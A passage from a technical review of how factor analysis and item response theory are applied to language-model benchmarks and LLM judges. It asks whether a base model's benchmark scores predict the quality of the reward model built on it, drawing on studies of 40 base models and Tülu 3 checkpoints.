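General progress over time therefore makes the factor look stronger than it is among models of the same age, but it doesn't create the factor. A sample of nineteen models is enough to support this conclusion, because the remaining component is far larger than random data would produce, but it is too small to support finer claims about how the factor has changed.

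On the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer calls this a real divergence, as developers moved from one common recipe to more specialised designs. However, each period contains only seven models. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.89 and 0.72, and with seven models the 95% confidence interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.42 to 0.98, which includes 0.72. Test ceilings could also have contributed. When most new models score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and its correlations with other benchmarks fall. Parallel analysis kept only one component in each period.

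The evidence for trade-offs beneath the general factor has a similar weakness. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as competition between abilities. But all five tests load about equally on that component, so removing it makes each model's residuals add up to roughly zero. The average correlation between the residuals must then be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not abilities compete. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53), although again across only 19 models.

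### Developers and shared quirks

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the fullest attempt to separate the sources of leaderboard scores. They used the same leaderboard as Kearns, so the two studies are not independent, but they analysed answers to individual questions from all six of its benchmarks, for more than 4,000 models. Unlike Kearns, they also took into account that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and so contain much less information than the same number of separately trained models would.

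Hardy and colleagues began with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which questions load on which factors and then checks how well that structure reproduces the data. They compared six structures across hundreds of random samples of questions. They chose a bifactor model, in which each question loads on a general factor and on a factor specific to its benchmark. This model fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in every sample.

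That is good evidence that the benchmarks share something, but weaker evidence about what each benchmark adds. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the bifactor model's fit (CFI) fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. They also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data.

The general factor was closely tied to model size, and size affected benchmark scores mostly through this factor. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor's scale, after controls for contributor and type of post-training. The change was 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and between −0.08 and 0.13 on the other five specific factors.

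To measure the other influences, Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among its possible sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks made up 43% of the variance, but these are the same for every model and can't affect rankings. The contributor accounted for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2% and the type of post-training for 1.9%. The contributor's share is about 15% of the variance that remains after excluding benchmark difficulty. In a related analysis, a single trend with model size, common to all benchmarks, explained 26% of that remaining variance.

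"Contributor" is only a rough substitute for "developer". It combines the account that submitted the model with whether the model was later withdrawn, and many of these accounts belong to people who modify other developers' models. After controls for size and post-training, contributor explained 3.0% of the variance in the latent ability scores. The developer's influence on the general factor therefore looks small in this sample, but the sample is weak evidence about differences between the large laboratories. A developer's influence is clearer in Epoch AI's second component, on which Anthropic's models took the top five places.

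Dependence among questions is a less visible problem. Once a factor model has accounted for ability, a model's success on one question should not help predict its success on another. Hardy and colleagues found that this assumption failed under all six structures. Success on some pairs of questions was still correlated, and every structure underestimated how closely the benchmarks were related. One possible cause is a trait such as the ability to produce answers in the expected format. If such a trait helps on many benchmarks, a factor analysis can easily count it as general ability.

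These adjustments matter most at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by their general factor scores with the controls in place, and the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. A developer who wants a strong base model can probably trust the broad ordering, but should give little weight to which model ranks first.

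### Scales fixed in advance

The results of factor analysis also depend on which models and tests are chosen, and controlling for model size doesn't fix this. The ADeLe Team, whose method Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, argues that this makes factor analysis a poor way to discover what abilities language models have. If nearly every model in a sample has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability produces no differences and can't appear as a factor. It may appear a year later, when some models have acquired it. Human abilities have a much more stable structure, and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests.

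The team instead defines the abilities first. ADeLe has 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, each with a written rubric for rating how much of that ability a question requires. The team builds a model's ability profile from its results on questions at each level, then compares the profile with a new question's requirements to estimate the chance of a correct answer. The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Across 14 benchmarks, the abilities that designers claimed to measure overlapped by at most 40% with those the questions required, and nine benchmarks had no overlap.

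The ADeLe Team reports predictions of which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. The average AUROC was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. AUROC is the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. These are good results, but a method can do well on this measure largely by recognising hard questions, whereas choosing a base model requires comparing models on the same questions. The 15 models are also old, the newest being from the generation of OpenAI's o1, and the team wants updated scales.

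Fixed scales keep definitions from changing with the sample, but they don't remove confounding, since a bigger or newer model could score higher on all 18. The ADeLe Team also thinks it inconsistent to claim that models have only one to three underlying abilities when their performance is known to be uneven. This objection applies to treating the factors as a complete list of abilities. It is weaker against a general factor that explains half or three quarters of the variance, because the rest leaves plenty of room for uneven performance.

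For reward models, the same approach would mean rating each preference pair by the abilities needed to tell which response is better. Spotting a bug in code, for example, would take different abilities from judging tone. These ratings could show where a base model's strengths are relevant, which a single factor score can't do.

### What a proxy for scale can predict

A factor can be useful for prediction even if it isn't an ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, which would be a real capacity that causes them. A developer needs only a reliable summary to predict how well a reward model will agree with human preferences. If bigger base models make better reward models, a factor score that largely reflects size will predict agreement across a range of sizes.

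Developers often have fixed limits on memory and computing, so they might have to choose among several models of about 8 billion parameters. If only the part of the factor that reflects model size predicts agreement with human preferences, the factor score can't help with that choice. Even for models of different sizes, the parameter count would be just as useful and easier to obtain.

If the factor reflects an ability that size only partly determines, it should still help predict agreement among models of equal size. In Kearns's raw analysis, size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, leaving 53% among such models. Suppose the same were true in the invented example, where factor scores and agreement correlated at 0.88. Among models of equal size, the correlation would drop only to about 0.80, provided that a given difference in factor score had the same effect on agreement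 as before. If size alone accounted for the correlation, it would drop to zero.

The evidence suggests that the factor is more than size. Tests remain correlated after analysts remove the effects of size or date, and the components predict unseen subtasks much better than size does. But all of those subtasks involve answering questions, and what the components capture beyond size might not carry over to judging. It could reflect better training data, which might well help a reward model, or practice with benchmark formats, which probably would not. Settling this requires comparing reward models built from equal-sized base models.

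Such a comparison should also include factors other than the general one, because post-training can change a model's profile without changing its size. Hardy and colleagues found that models using a chat template, the fixed layout that marks turns in a conversation, scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to instruction following. They scored 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Two base models of the same size can therefore have similar general scores but differ in whether they detect that a response ignored the user's request, which many of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs test.

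## What does item response theory add, for benchmarks and for judges?

Most of the studies above start from a model's average score on each benchmark. An average weights easy and hard questions equally, and it allows a fair comparison only between models that took the same test. Item response theory (IRT) uses the individual answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, on one scale, so models that took different tests can still be comparable. A preference pair can be an item on such a scale just as a mathematics problem can, which makes IRT a natural tool for comparing how well models answer with how well they judge.

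### One item and two models

The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability that model m answers item j correctly as

P = σ(θ_m − b_j)

Here θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The formula is the same as Bradley-Terry, with the item's difficulty in place of the second response's score.

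The two-parameter version adds the item's discrimination, a_j, which does much the same job as a loading in factor analysis:

P = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

In the one-parameter version, a strong model with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance of getting an item with a difficulty of 0.5 right, and a weak model with an ability of 0 has a 38% chance. If the item has a discrimination of 2, the chances are 88% and 27%, which separates the two models more sharply. With a discrimination of 0, both models would have a 50% chance and the item would be useless for comparing them.

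The multidimensional version gives each model a list of abilities, Θ_m, and each item a list of loadings, K_j:

P = σ(a_j(K_j · Θ_m − b_j))

Suppose the item above loads 0.8 on mathematics and 0.6 on reading. A model with abilities of 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading gets a weighted sum of 1.6, and so does a model with abilities of 0.5 and 2. Both have a 90% chance of answering the item correctly, because the second model's skill in reading makes up for its weakness in mathematics.

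IRT's formula includes the S-shaped curve, so it doesn't need an extra factor just to separate easy tests from hard ones. It can also spread out models whose scores are all close to the maximum. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five standard units in estimated ability. But the rank correlation between the abilities and the raw scores was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, so IRT hardly changed the order of the models. A gap that close to the maximum also depends on few answers.

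### Putting benchmarks and models on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method still works because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them share some benchmarks with each.

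The formula alone doesn't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They also checked the scale against the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured in human working time, which they had not used to build the scale. Capability predicted the logarithm of that length with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A latent score can therefore predict an outside measure better than a typical single benchmark does.

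The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale that combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the same formula but a Bayesian fit, so each model gets a range of plausible values as well as a score. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

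| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better for separating two models near 145, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

A single number cannot capture differences in models' strengths, such as the Claude profile in Epoch AI's second component. Ho and colleagues' predictions were too low for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for Google's Gemini models on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, which could well describe a good reward model. The index also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out Elo-style ratings such as WebDev Arena's, which come from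 people's votes and bear directly on human preference.

Another problem with fitting whole-benchmark scores is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the answers would be the same. Fitting individual questions avoids this.

### Estimating ability from a few questions

Once researchers know the items' parameters, they can choose the most useful questions for a new model. The information in one answer is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. For the item with a discrimination of 2, it is 0.42 for the strong model and 0.79 for the weak one, whose answer is harder to predict. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is at best 1 divided by the square root of the total. Fourteen items that each provide 0.79 would reduce the weak model's standard error to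 about 0.3.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* applies this to 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Its formula gives every item a general ability, G_m, plus a weighted sum of three further abilities:

P = σ(a_j(G_m + K_j · Θ_m − b_j))

In each of 20 trials, the researchers estimated the item parameters from 55 models. They tested the other ten models, choosing each question based on the answers so far. After 16 questions per model, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not been tested on with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. When they also considered how many tokens each question needs, the total required to get below 7 points fell from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

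This is impressive, but the 55 other models had already been evaluated on those 112 tasks. To predict how well a reward model judges the same way, a developer would need the choices of dozens of other reward models on the same preference pairs. An error of 6 or 7 points is also too large to help choose between two base models whose reward models differ by two or three points.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tried to do without such data by estimating an item's parameters from its text. Their method worked well on new questions that resembled the training questions, but unevenly on other kinds. It could still partly rank models on a given question, which is what choosing a base model requires, but its ranking of questions for a given model was often close to chance. Even these results overstate typical performance, because they are 90th percentiles, and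 about nine in ten questions or models scored below them.

### Auditing preference pairs

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models, six of them reward models, to 20,986 items. About 70% of the items came from four benchmarks for judges and reward models, including RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The rest were multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

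Their main aim was to find wrong labels, for which they used a four-parameter formula:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The floor, c, is roughly the chance of guessing the labelled answer. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model picks it. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the fit with d at 0 is better, stronger models pick the labelled answer less often than weaker ones do, which suggests that the label is wrong.

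The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those tested. GPT-5.4 reviewed the labels and classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method flagged fewer than 1% of RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, 10% of its Chat Hard pairs, and 32% of the pairs in the hardest chat section of another benchmark, RM-Bench. RM-Bench often pairs a terse correct response with a detailed one that has an error inserted, and a reader may reasonably prefer the detailed one.

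When the strongest models disagree with the label on a mathematics problem, their disagreement is good evidence that the label is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence on a matter of taste. If people prefer one response and strong models prefer the other, the method will flag the human label, and GPT-5.4 can't settle the dispute because it is a strong model itself. Land and Bikel treat the flags only as a list of items to review.

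Their most relevant result is a by-product. They used one ability scale for answering questions and judging responses, then measured how far each model departed from its overall level on each type of test. The reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on mathematics. These departures are consistent but modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across all models.

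The slopes were between 14.6 and 15 (the maximum that Land and Bikel allowed) for JudgeBench's pairs on reasoning, mathematics and coding, but only 6.6 for RewardBench's Chat section and 3.6 for RewardBench 2's Factuality section. Judging whether a proof or program is correct therefore seems to follow the shared ability more closely than judging chat does, although wrong labels would also lower a slope.

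None of this shows that answering and judging are the same ability. Land and Bikel assumed a single scale, and 62% of the items used to fit it were preference items, so it mainly measures judging. They also tested finished reward models without comparing them with their base models.

The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that the method flagged on preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its developers may have trained it on similar data or tuned it to the benchmark. Either way, some of its measured agreement probably doesn't reflect better judgement.

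### Many items and few models

Psychologists developed IRT for exams that thousands of people take. A language-model benchmark often has thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models to test on them. Those models are not a random sample, since many are closely related, and their abilities may cluster instead of following the bell curve that IRT methods often assume. These problems make calibration, the estimation of each item's difficulty and discrimination, unreliable.

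Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that asking the same model again doesn't help, because it adds no new test-taker. In their simulations, the error in the item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. By that rule, a study with 40 reward models, the number Ahrabian and colleagues trained, would have five times the error of a study with 1,000.

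Takayama and Shimizu propose to get more out of each model by using the probability it gives to the correct option. Two models may both choose the right option, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.4. Marking them right or wrong gives both a 1, whereas the new method keeps the 0.9 and the 0.4. It looks for the abilities and item parameters that minimise

−Σ [q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

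where P comes from the two-parameter formula and q is the observed response. For a model that reveals its probabilities, q can be anything from 0 to 1. For other models it is 0 or 1, so both kinds can share one scale.

In a simulation that started with 100 models marked right or wrong, adding 50 models scored by the probability they gave the correct answer improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 marked right or wrong. But the simulation assumed that the probabilities were less noisy and that both kinds of score had the same expected value. The second assumption failed on real data from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where right-or-wrong marking tended to give higher ability estimates for the 22 models scored both ways. A model that puts 60% on the correct option scores 0.6 by probability but usually scores 1 when marked right or wrong.

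The same idea could work for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns any two scores into a probability. In the Everest example, the reward model would get 0.93 for that pair instead of 1. However, some reward models produce larger score gaps than others, so researchers would first have to make their probabilities comparable. The method suits reasoning judges less well, because their verdicts are close to all-or-nothing.

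### What IRT studies of judges measure

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied seven LLM judges that give ratings, for example from 1 to 5. They used the graded response model, which extends IRT to ordered categories:

P(rating of text j is at least k) = σ(α_p(θ_j − β_pk))

In this formula, θ_j is the quality of the text, not the ability of the judge. The texts are in effect the test-takers, and the judge's prompt p is the test, with its own discrimination α_p and thresholds β_pk.

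The analysis has two stages. In the first, which needs no human ratings, Choi and colleagues made small changes to each prompt, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much the judge's behaviour changed. They also calculated reliability, the share of variance in the judge's quality estimates that is not estimation error. The second stage compares these estimates with estimates from human ratings.

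GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.84 when rating helpfulness, and the smaller GPT-4o mini had 0.67, just below the usual threshold of 0.7. All seven judges fell well below the threshold when rating whether chat replies were understandable. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to wording in text tasks, but their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 don't support this. The version with 235 billion parameters was steadier than the one with 30 billion on only 7 of the 14 text criteria.

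Alignment with humans did not improve consistently with size. This doesn't settle whether capability improves agreement, because the alignment measure compares the overall distributions of quality estimates. A judge could match the human distribution while giving high ratings to texts that humans rated low.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, did estimate the ability of the judge. They had 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, sort school science answers into five categories, such as correct, contradictory or irrelevant. A grading decision counted as right if it matched the expert label. They used a Rasch model with an added term, u, for a grader's particular strength or weakness on question t:

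P = σ(θ_i − b_j + u_it)

Cong and colleagues' estimates of grading ability were very stable. When they split the student answers in half and estimated ability from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher. Estimates of the answers' difficulty were less stable, correlating at about 0.79, as expected with only 17 graders. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, even the most robust of the models they highlight was right only 16.6% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among five categories. This result is partly circular, since an answer counts as hard when the models get it wrong. Some of the expert labels may also be debatable.

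In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the same group (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) then compared which cases people and language models find hard to rate. They used ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. They fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the criterion, and called a case hard if the ratings still differed a lot from its predictions. The rank correlation between human and language-model estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness. With only expert raters and larger language models, it rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness.

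Hardness estimates based on three to eight people are noisy, which lowers the correlation, but the differences between criteria were large. For a summary's factual consistency with its source, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A difficulty scale calibrated on models is therefore a poor guide to which pairs people find hard.

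*GIM* (2026) used five LLM judges to mark other models' work. Estimates of those models' abilities based on different judges' marks correlated at 0.996, so the choice of judge barely affected the ranking. The judges could still share preferences that people don't have, which their agreement would hide.

### A joint model of solving and judging

The studies above estimate the ability to solve problems and the ability to judge separately, usually on different models. Land and Bikel combine problem-solving and judging items but assume one ability for both. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) and *S2J* (2025) compare answering with judging in the same models, but use raw success rates. No published study seems to have estimated two latent abilities for the same models and reported their correlation.

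A two-dimensional IRT model could do so. Let S_m be a model's solving ability and J_m its judging ability. For benchmark question j and preference pair q,

P(correct answer to j) = σ(a_j(S_m − b_j))

P(labelled response in q) = ½ + ½ σ(a_q(J_m − b_q))

The second formula starts at ½ because guessing is right half the time. Each ability would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, and the fit would estimate the correlation r between them. Test noise lowers the correlation between two ordinary scores, but r is the correlation between the abilities themselves.

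For reward models, researchers would estimate S_m from the base model's benchmark answers and J_m from the choices of the reward model built on it. All the reward models would need the same preference data and training method. Researchers could also let both abilities depend on the number of parameters, so that r would measure whether solving ability predicts judging ability among models of equal size.

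Suppose r is 0.8. A base model one standard deviation above average in solving would then have an expected judging ability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Within one standard deviation of that expected value, agreement would range from 77% to 90% on pairs with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The value of r would also be uncertain. An estimate of 0.8 from forty base models would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.89, even with no error in the ability estimates.

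The model could also let each kind of preference pair load on both solving and judging ability. Pairs about broken code might load mostly on solving, while pairs about tone might load mostly on the part of judging that benchmark scores can't predict.

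## Do a base model's benchmark scores predict the reward model built on it?

Base models with higher benchmark scores tend to make better reward models, at least when the comparison covers a wide range of sizes. But parameter count alone predicts much of the same variation, and no study has shown that benchmark scores can identify the best base model among several of similar size. Changing the preference data can also change which base model makes the best reward model.

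### Forty base models and one preference dataset

Half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 used one of Meta's Llama 3 models as a base. Llama models may be especially good for this purpose, or few people may have tried anything else. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore trained reward models from 40 chat models by ten developers. The models ranged from 0.5 billion parameters to 10.3 billion, the largest size their hardware could train.

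The researchers used the same preference data, HelpSteer2, for every base model. People had labelled this data in two ways, so the researchers could train two reward models from each base model. One was a standard Bradley-Terry model, trained on preference pairs. The other learned to predict people's ratings of a response for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and combined the predicted ratings into one score. They tuned the learning rate separately for each base model so that a poor setting would not disadvantage any of them.

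The outcome was each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over the benchmark's four sections. To check the labels, three annotators judged 50 of the pairs that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. Their majority verdict matched RewardBench's label 98% of the time, so most of these errors seem to be the models' mistakes rather than errors in the labels.

The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best alternative.

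| Size of base model | Rating-based reward models | Bradley-Terry reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Llama 3.2 1B 67.8, Qwen2.5 1.5B 78.6 | Llama 3.2 1B 55.6, Gemma 2 2B 69.9 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Llama 3.2 3B 77.7, Qwen2.5 3B 80.8 | Llama 3.2 3B 56.9, Qwen2.5 3B 70.5 |
| Over 6 billion | Llama 3.1 8B 83.2, Gemma 2 9B 88.1 | Llama 3.1 8B 68.7, Qwen2.5 7B 76.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues give the gains over Llama as 3 to 14%, evidently meaning percentage points. The largest gain is partly due to size, since Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B. But size can't explain all the variation, because the 21 rating-based reward models with base models of more than 6 billion parameters ranged from 72.2% to 88.1%.

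Some of that variation comes from general progress between generations. Alibaba released three generations of its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 2024, and the rating-based reward models built on them scored 75.2%, 81.0% and 86.5%. The versions with 1.5 to 1.8 billion parameters improved from 63.0% to 72.9% and then 78.6%, but the half-billion versions got slightly worse. The gains at the two larger sizes are good evidence that something other than size matters, and the newer models' greater ability is an obvious candidate. But they don't show that benchmark scores measure the part of that ability that a reward model needs.

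### Strong correlations, weak shortlists

Partly following Ruan and colleagues' approach, the researchers collected the base models' scores on 33 benchmarks, along with their parameter counts and the amount of text they were trained on. Scores on several benchmarks correlated with the reward models' accuracy at 0.8 or more. The correlation was strongest for ANLI, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. People wrote the ANLI items specifically to fool earlier language models.

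Correlations were much lower for RewardBench's Chat section. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of scores, which they give as about 90 to 95%. Their full results range from 84.6% to 97.2%, but most are close together. With 358 pairs, the standard error for a model with a true accuracy of 94% is 1.3 points, so noise accounts for a fair share of the differences between models. Chat Hard had far more variation to predict, with scores from 31.6% to 75.4%.

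A high correlation over 40 models is not enough for a developer who can afford to train only a handful. The study therefore also measured coverage at k, the share of the truly best k base models that a predictor also places in its top k:

coverage at k = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k

Ranking base models by parameter count, for example, gives 40% coverage at k = 5. The five largest in the study include two of the five that made the best rating-based reward models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon3 10B. At k = 10, coverage is 60% or 70%, depending on how one breaks a tie between models of the same size. Random choice would average 12.5% at k = 5 and 25% at k = 10.

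For their main comparison, Ahrabian and colleagues kept only the benchmarks with at least 40% coverage at k = 5 and 70% at k = 10. Parameter count alone met or narrowly missed that standard. ANLI had the best coverage of the individual benchmarks, but even the better benchmarks missed many of the top models. Coverage at k = 30 was higher but uninformative, because a random shortlist of 30 out of 40 models would contain three quarters of the best 30 on average.

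### Combining benchmarks in a regression

The next step was to combine the predictors. Ordinary regression would be hopeless here, because 35 predictors can fit the scores of 40 models almost perfectly even if the predictors are random numbers. Ahrabian and colleagues used an elastic net, which penalises large weights. In its standard form, it minimises

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α [ρ Σ |wⱼ| + ½ (1 − ρ) Σ wⱼ²]

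Here yᵢ is the accuracy of reward model i, ŷᵢ is its predicted accuracy, n is the number of models and wⱼ is the weight of predictor j. A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The sum of absolute weights pushes many weights to exactly zero, and ρ sets that sum's share of the penalty.

Only five predictors kept a weight:

- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which test whether a model can write short, correct Python programs.
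- ToxiGen, which tests whether it can recognise hateful statements about minority groups.
- IFEval, which tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
- The number of parameters.

The researchers point out that these resemble the sections of RewardBench. Coding should help with Reasoning, where 69% of the pairs are about code, and ToxiGen should help with Safety. That is plausible, but the list doesn't show that these are the five abilities that make a good judge. When several predictors carry nearly the same information, an elastic net may keep one and drop the others, and a slightly different set of models could change which one it keeps. ANLI, for example, got a weight of zero even though it had the highest correlation of all the benchmarks.

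The combined prediction improved coverage by an average of 18% over the benchmark with the highest correlation, for k from 5 to 10. If that means percentage points, a shortlist would contain one or two more of the best models.

However, Ahrabian and colleagues measured this gain by calculating the regression's coverage of the same 40 models they had fitted it to. They used cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the models at a time, only to choose the regression's settings. Testing on the same models favours the regression over a single benchmark, which has no weights to fit. The 18% is best treated as an upper estimate until someone repeats the test on new models.

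Holding out models at random would still be too easy a test. Eleven of the 40 models belong to the Qwen family, and three are successive checkpoints of one model, so a held-out model would often be closely related to models used to fit the regression. A developer considering a new family needs predictions for a family that was not used in the fit.

### How much do the benchmarks add to size?

The regression's mean absolute error was 3.2%, again presumably in percentage points. Guessing the average score for every rating-based reward model would give an error of about 6.5 points. A straight line based only on the logarithm of parameter count has an error of 3.8 points on the same 40 scores and a correlation of 0.79 with them. The four benchmarks therefore reduce the error by less than a point compared with parameter count alone.

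Benchmarks might still be useful for comparing models of the same size. But the study doesn't report correlations within its size groups, so it doesn't show whether the general factor still helps predict how well a model judges after accounting for size.

Ahrabian and colleagues reduced the error to 1.7% by adding estimates of what was in each base model's training data. They took 200,000 documents from each of five sources (GitHub, books, arXiv, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange) and calculated the average log probability that each model assigns to the words in them. A higher value suggests that the model was trained on similar text.

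This result is intriguing but hard to interpret. The researchers ran the estimates on only some of the models, and assigned the largest model's values to other members of its family that had trained on the same amount of text. The five new predictors can therefore act as a label for the family. For instance, a regression could use them to account for Qwen models doing better than their size suggests, without isolating any effect of training on GitHub data. That would not help predict results for a new family. The paper also doesn't report whether either error was measured on models left out of the fit.

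### The result depends on the kind of reward model

All of these correlations are for rating-based reward models. The more common Bradley-Terry models produced a very different ranking, and the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.37 across the 40 base models. Falcon3 10B ranked third with rating-based training, at 85.9%, but near the bottom with Bradley-Terry training, at 57.7%. Bradley-Terry scores correlate with the logarithm of parameter count at only 0.28.

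The Bradley-Terry models in the 40-model study evidently performed far below what their base models could support. Their ranking therefore reflects how well the training happened to go, and is weak evidence that the base model hardly matters. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training, and HelpSteer2 is a small dataset. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used much larger datasets to train Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and these scored about 89% on the original RewardBench, compared with 68.7% in the 40-model study. Even so, the strong correlations remain unconfirmed for Bradley-Terry models, the most common type of reward model.

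In an appendix, Ahrabian and colleagues also applied PCA to the benchmark scores and found that five components explained about 97% of the variance. One component seemed to combine mathematics and coding, but most had no obvious interpretation. The researchers did not test whether these latent factors predict the reward models' accuracy. One more regression on their data would show whether the first component predicts it better than ANLI, the plain average or parameter count.

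### A test with three versions of one model

Comparing different base models always mixes the effect of ability with the effects of size, developer and training data. Comparing successive checkpoints of one model avoids most of this problem. The Allen Institute for AI released three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The first was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The second was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The third was further trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards for answers that a program can verify.

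*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports each checkpoint's own benchmark scores, including an average over 12 tests. The table lists some of these scores beside the rating-based reward models that Ahrabian and colleagues built on the same checkpoints.

| | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Checkpoint's own scores* | | | |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
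| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| *Reward model's agreement* | | | |
| RewardBench overall | 84.2 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Chat Hard | 70.8 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 84.9 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| Reasoning | 85.8 | 80.1 | 78.5 |

Agreement with human preferences did not follow general ability across these checkpoints. The final checkpoint had the highest average benchmark score but made the worst reward model. That score rose by 4.5 points while the reward model's accuracy fell by 4.0 points.

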